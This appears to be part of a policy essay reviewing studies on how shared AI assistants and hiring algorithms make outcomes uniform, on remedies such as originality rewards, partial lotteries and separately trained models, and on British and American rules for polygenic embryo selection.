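In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) analyzed essays by 247 people. Each person wrote one argumentative and one creative piece, with about five minutes for each. Some wrote alone, some had either Claude or ChatGPT, and some had both. When people had both, the two assistants had different roles. On argumentative essays, for example, one raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence.

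| | No assistant | One assistant | Two assistants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average similarity of ideas | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.737 |
| Gain in quality over writing alone (1–5 scale) | – | 0.33 | 0.23 |

With one assistant, people's ideas became slightly more alike, a statistically significant effect. With two, their ideas were about as varied as those of people who wrote alone. However, the difference in variety between one assistant and two fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065), and the difference in quality between those groups could also be due to chance.

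The experiment added a second model and specialized roles at the same time, so it can't show which mattered. The one-assistant group also included users of both Claude and ChatGPT. A class in which everyone used the same product might lose more variety, and so have more to regain.

People with two assistants also felt overwhelmed or confused more often than people with one, and found the help less useful. Users can open a second assistant without anyone's permission, but they have little reason to put up with the distraction if the benefit is that their essays resemble other people's less.

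### Rewarding originality

A reward for originality gives each writer a reason to care about variety. Jo and Raghavan (2026) tested this in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, with 200 people writing short stories and 400 writing sales pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group could use an AI assistant. Some people competed for bonuses for the most original work, while others earned a bonus for meeting a standard of technical quality.

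Among people who used AI for the camera pitches, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied pitches on six of seven embedding measures. Most results for the stories were in the same direction but were not statistically significant. The reward did not fully restore variety. Across both tasks and both kinds of reward, work written with AI was significantly more similar than unaided work in 19 of 28 comparisons.

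The gain in variety seems to have come mainly from people's own writing. In the camera task, the typical writer took 87% of the pitch's three-word sequences from the AI when rewarded for quality, and 67% when rewarded for originality. In the story task, people rewarded for originality spent up to 50% longer writing prompts, without a matching gain in variety. People with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text.

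Technical quality was modestly lower among those rewarded for originality. That doesn't explain all of the added variety, because even camera pitches with the same quality score were more varied when the reward was for originality. But the originality bonus was competitive, while the quality bonus was open to anyone who met the standard, so competition may have contributed.

A teacher could use this remedy, because teachers see the whole class's work and set the marking criteria. It is harder to use where nobody compares the results. For example, an office worker writing a routine report gets no credit for making it different from reports at other companies.

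### Can one assistant behave like many?

A provider could also vary its assistant's personality or instructions from one user to the next. Kumar and colleagues did not test this; in their study, everyone with two assistants got the same pair of roles for a given type of essay. Personas alone probably won't be enough, since the writing still lacked variety when Dong and Yakura had models simulate individual writers. A persona specifies some details, but the model still fills in the rest with likely ones.

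Random choice may work better, as it did in the coordination game when models picked from their own lists of answers.

Providers could also tune their models less strongly toward the highest-rated answer. In the invented example of metaphors about time, doubling β from 0.05 to 0.1 would reduce the chance that two users get the same metaphor from 64% to 42%, while the average rating would fall from 0.78 to 0.76. The drop in rating is small because raters liked the three metaphors almost equally, and it would be larger if the alternatives were much worse. A company that competes on the ratings of single answers still has no reason to accept a lower rating.

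### Drawing lots

Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argued in 2024 that machine learning systems often need some randomness to allocate scarce goods fairly. Like Broome, they give weight to slightly weaker claims, which a strict ranking ignores. The ranking is also uncertain, and if many institutions use it, the same people can lose every time.

A partial lottery leaves the clear cases to the algorithm and chooses at random among the close ones. In the earlier example, 100 people apply to the same ten employers, whose shared algorithm passes the top 50 to recruiters. If each employer instead passes the top 40 and draws ten more at random from the 20 people ranked 41st to 60th, someone ranked 55th goes from having no chance of reaching a recruiter to having a 99.9% chance of reaching at least one. The employers must hold separate draws, because a shared draw would exclude the same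 ten people everywhere. Even with separate draws, people ranked below 60th still don't reach any recruiter.

The objection to a lottery is that employers knowingly pass over people with better scores. On average, five of the people ranked 41st to 50th lose their place at each employer to someone ranked lower. If 30% of the higher group and 28% of the lower group are suitable, each employer's recruiters see 0.1 fewer suitable applicants. If the figures are 40% and 20%, they see one fewer. The loss therefore grows with how well the algorithm's ranking separates the two groups by suitability.

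A person who loses the lottery may still feel wronged, and Hedden and Raghavan would ask why fairness should favor the weaker candidate. When scores are close, one answer is that nobody knows which candidate is weaker. A lottery also provides evidence about people the algorithm would otherwise always reject, which could show that their scores are too low.

An employer could on its own introduce a partial lottery, and a vendor could build one into its software. Combining many judgments into one algorithm would also reduce mistakes.

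### Can models trained on the same data fail separately?

Vendors might prefer to keep the shared data but train models on it that err on different people. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) work out in *Monoculture Robust Learning* when this is possible for yes-or-no decisions. They ask how often k models, each accurate overall, all misjudge the same person.

Training each model on its own dataset solves much of the problem. If a model has probability q of misjudging a certain person, the probability that k models trained on independent datasets all misjudge that person is qᵏ. At q = 0.1, five models all misjudge the person once in 100,000 times. But at q = 0.9 they all do so 59% of the time, so even separate training does little for people whom the method usually misjudges.

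Many training methods involve random choices, such as the order in which they process the data. If those choices caused a mistake, retraining on the same dataset with different random choices may correct it, but if the data caused it, every model trained on that dataset is likely to repeat it.

Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 comes from an unusual background, and a model can learn to recognize such people only from an example. The probability that a dataset of n people contains no such example is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% for 1,000 people and 5% for 3,000. Getting below 1% takes about 4,600 people, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 more. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any learning method needs a dataset larger by a factor that grows with log(1/γ) to reduce the chance of shared failure to γ.

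They also prove a positive result for methods that are "pointwise replicable." If such a method makes the same random choices on two fresh datasets, it gives the same verdict on any one person with probability at least 1 − ρ. When q is below one half, training k times on one dataset with new random choices makes all the models fail that person with probability at most

(2q + √ρ)ᵏ,

except for an unlucky fraction of datasets no larger than √ρ. The result is surprising because it gets variety from a method chosen for its consistency. Since the data hardly affect the verdict, most of the remaining mistakes must come from the random choices, which differ each time.

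At q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0001, the limit for five models is about 1 in 2,450, and it holds for at least 99% of datasets. But a ρ that small would multiply the data needed by tens of millions, ignoring constants, while using five separate datasets would multiply it only by five. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend separate datasets unless someone needs replicability for another reason.

Splitting a fixed amount of data between two models can make shared failures rarer than giving both users one model trained on all of it. The proof assumes that some available rule makes no mistakes. Each model may also be less accurate on its own. A lender might refuse this arrangement because the lower accuracy would cost it money, while the benefit would go to applicants who can borrow elsewhere.

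These results apply better to loans than to jobs, where keeping one person from being rejected everywhere means someone else misses out. Applying them might also not have helped much at pymetrics, where many of the shared rejections probably came from reusing one set of game results. Letting people replay the games sooner would address that reuse directly.

### Should the state limit what parents select?

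The main dispute over embryo selection is who should decide. Gyngell and Douglas argue that states have a moral reason to prevent choices that together reduce human wellbeing. One objection is that parents have a right to choose their children's genes. Gyngell and Douglas answer that owning your own body doesn't give you ownership of your child's, and that children aren't property, since parents may not sell or destroy them. Parents have wide freedom in raising children, but compulsory schooling and laws against neglect already limit it.

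The philosopher John Harris would allow limits on reproductive technology only to prevent serious harms that are "real and present." Gyngell and Douglas reply that a state may stop a parent from giving a child a poison that acts years later, or one that kills only 1% of the time. Limits can also be justified when each person contributes little to the harm. Governments ban burning household waste even though one household's smoke does little damage.

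*The principle of genomic liberty* defends the opposite default, a right of parents to choose their children's genomes without state interference. The right has six possible exceptions. A state could restrict choices that are clearly very unsafe, remove a core part of human nature, do extreme harm to other citizens, use someone's DNA without consent, or leave the child permanently unable to communicate its state of mind. It could also step in when parents are too impaired to judge.

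The essay's exception for harm to others is narrow. It might cover making a child so disagreeable and careless that extreme psychopathy was likely, but not milder versions of those traits. The essay accepts that if everyone chose very tall sons, nobody would be better off and everyone would be less healthy. It would still keep the choice legal and rely on social disapproval or on professional bodies, which could require a waiting period. It gives especially strong protection to choices that move a child closer to the average, because they rarely harm others.

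The two sides differ mainly over how to count harm. One tall boy does no noticeable harm to anyone, so if the state judges each choice separately, a race for height will never fall under the exception, however much harm it does in total. Gyngell and Douglas count the combined harm of all the choices. According to the essay, selected children will grow up and report whether their parents chose badly. Those reports could reveal harm to the children, but not that the population had become more vulnerable to an epidemic.

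The sides may be closer than this suggests. *The principle of genomic liberty* allows new limits if a choice turns out to have truly unacceptable results, and Gyngell and Douglas doubt there will ever be enough evidence to justify a specific limit.

### Britain and the United States

British law permits embryo testing only for listed purposes, and testing for an inherited disease requires a particular risk of a serious condition. In *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence*, Peter Thompson, chief executive of Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), explains that polygenic scores don't qualify. A clinician who acts on a preference based on such scores breaks the law, even if the scoring was done abroad. Thompson objects to the weak evidence and the chance of rejecting healthy embryos, rather than to collective harm.

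The ban is difficult to enforce. Femtech World reports that Herasight has worked with couples at British clinics, with no suggestion that the company broke any rules. British consent forms routinely ask patients whether they prefer a particular embryo, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK*. Patients don't have to say why. The article argues that the law makes patients less safe, because couples can get scores from abroad but their doctors can't help them interpret the results.

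It also maintains that patients have a legal right to their embryos' data. The HFEA disagrees, and at its May meeting it decided to publish a statement that data which can't lawfully guide treatment are not the patient's personal data (*Authority meeting*, 2026). At the same meeting, it agreed in principle that clinics testing for one approved condition may also look for some others.

Haining and colleagues found that in 2024 the United States had no overarching law on embryo testing, only consumer protection and professional guidance. ASRM advises against routine polygenic screening, but its advice doesn't bind the companies. Haining and colleagues point out that guidance is more effective in Australia and Britain because clinics there must follow it to keep their accreditation. They also warn that professional bodies exist partly to protect their own members, and that strict rules can send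 patients abroad.

### Who has both the data and the motive?

| Problem | Who has the data | Who would gain from a remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People's writing becomes alike | AI companies | Readers, and writers whose originality pays |
| The same applicants fail everywhere | Screening vendors | Those applicants |
| Embryo selection has side effects | Testing companies have the scores, and health services have the later illnesses | Future parents and children |

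Regulators could require each hiring vendor to report how many applicants it recommended to none of the employers they applied to. This would give the data to a body with a reason to act on it. Pymetrics' records were detailed enough for researchers to calculate this number. Vendors would bear the cost of reporting, and regulators would need a way to track people who applied through several vendors.

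AI companies could regularly publish how much their assistants' answers to the same open-ended request vary, without revealing anyone's conversations. Companies whose assistants gave more varied answers might then advertise that. But the figures wouldn't show what people did with the suggestions, so schools and publishers would still have to compare finished work.

For embryos, no single organization has all the data needed to detect side effects. A testing company knows which embryo had the best score, but not necessarily which one the parents chose or how the child fared. A health service might treat the child decades later without knowing that the parents had used a score. Parents can observe only their own children, and companies that find side effects risk losing customers. A public registry could link the records, but no government has much reason to pay for one while so few screened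 children have been born. Bans make the data harder to collect, because couples who select in secret are unlikely to report it to a registry.
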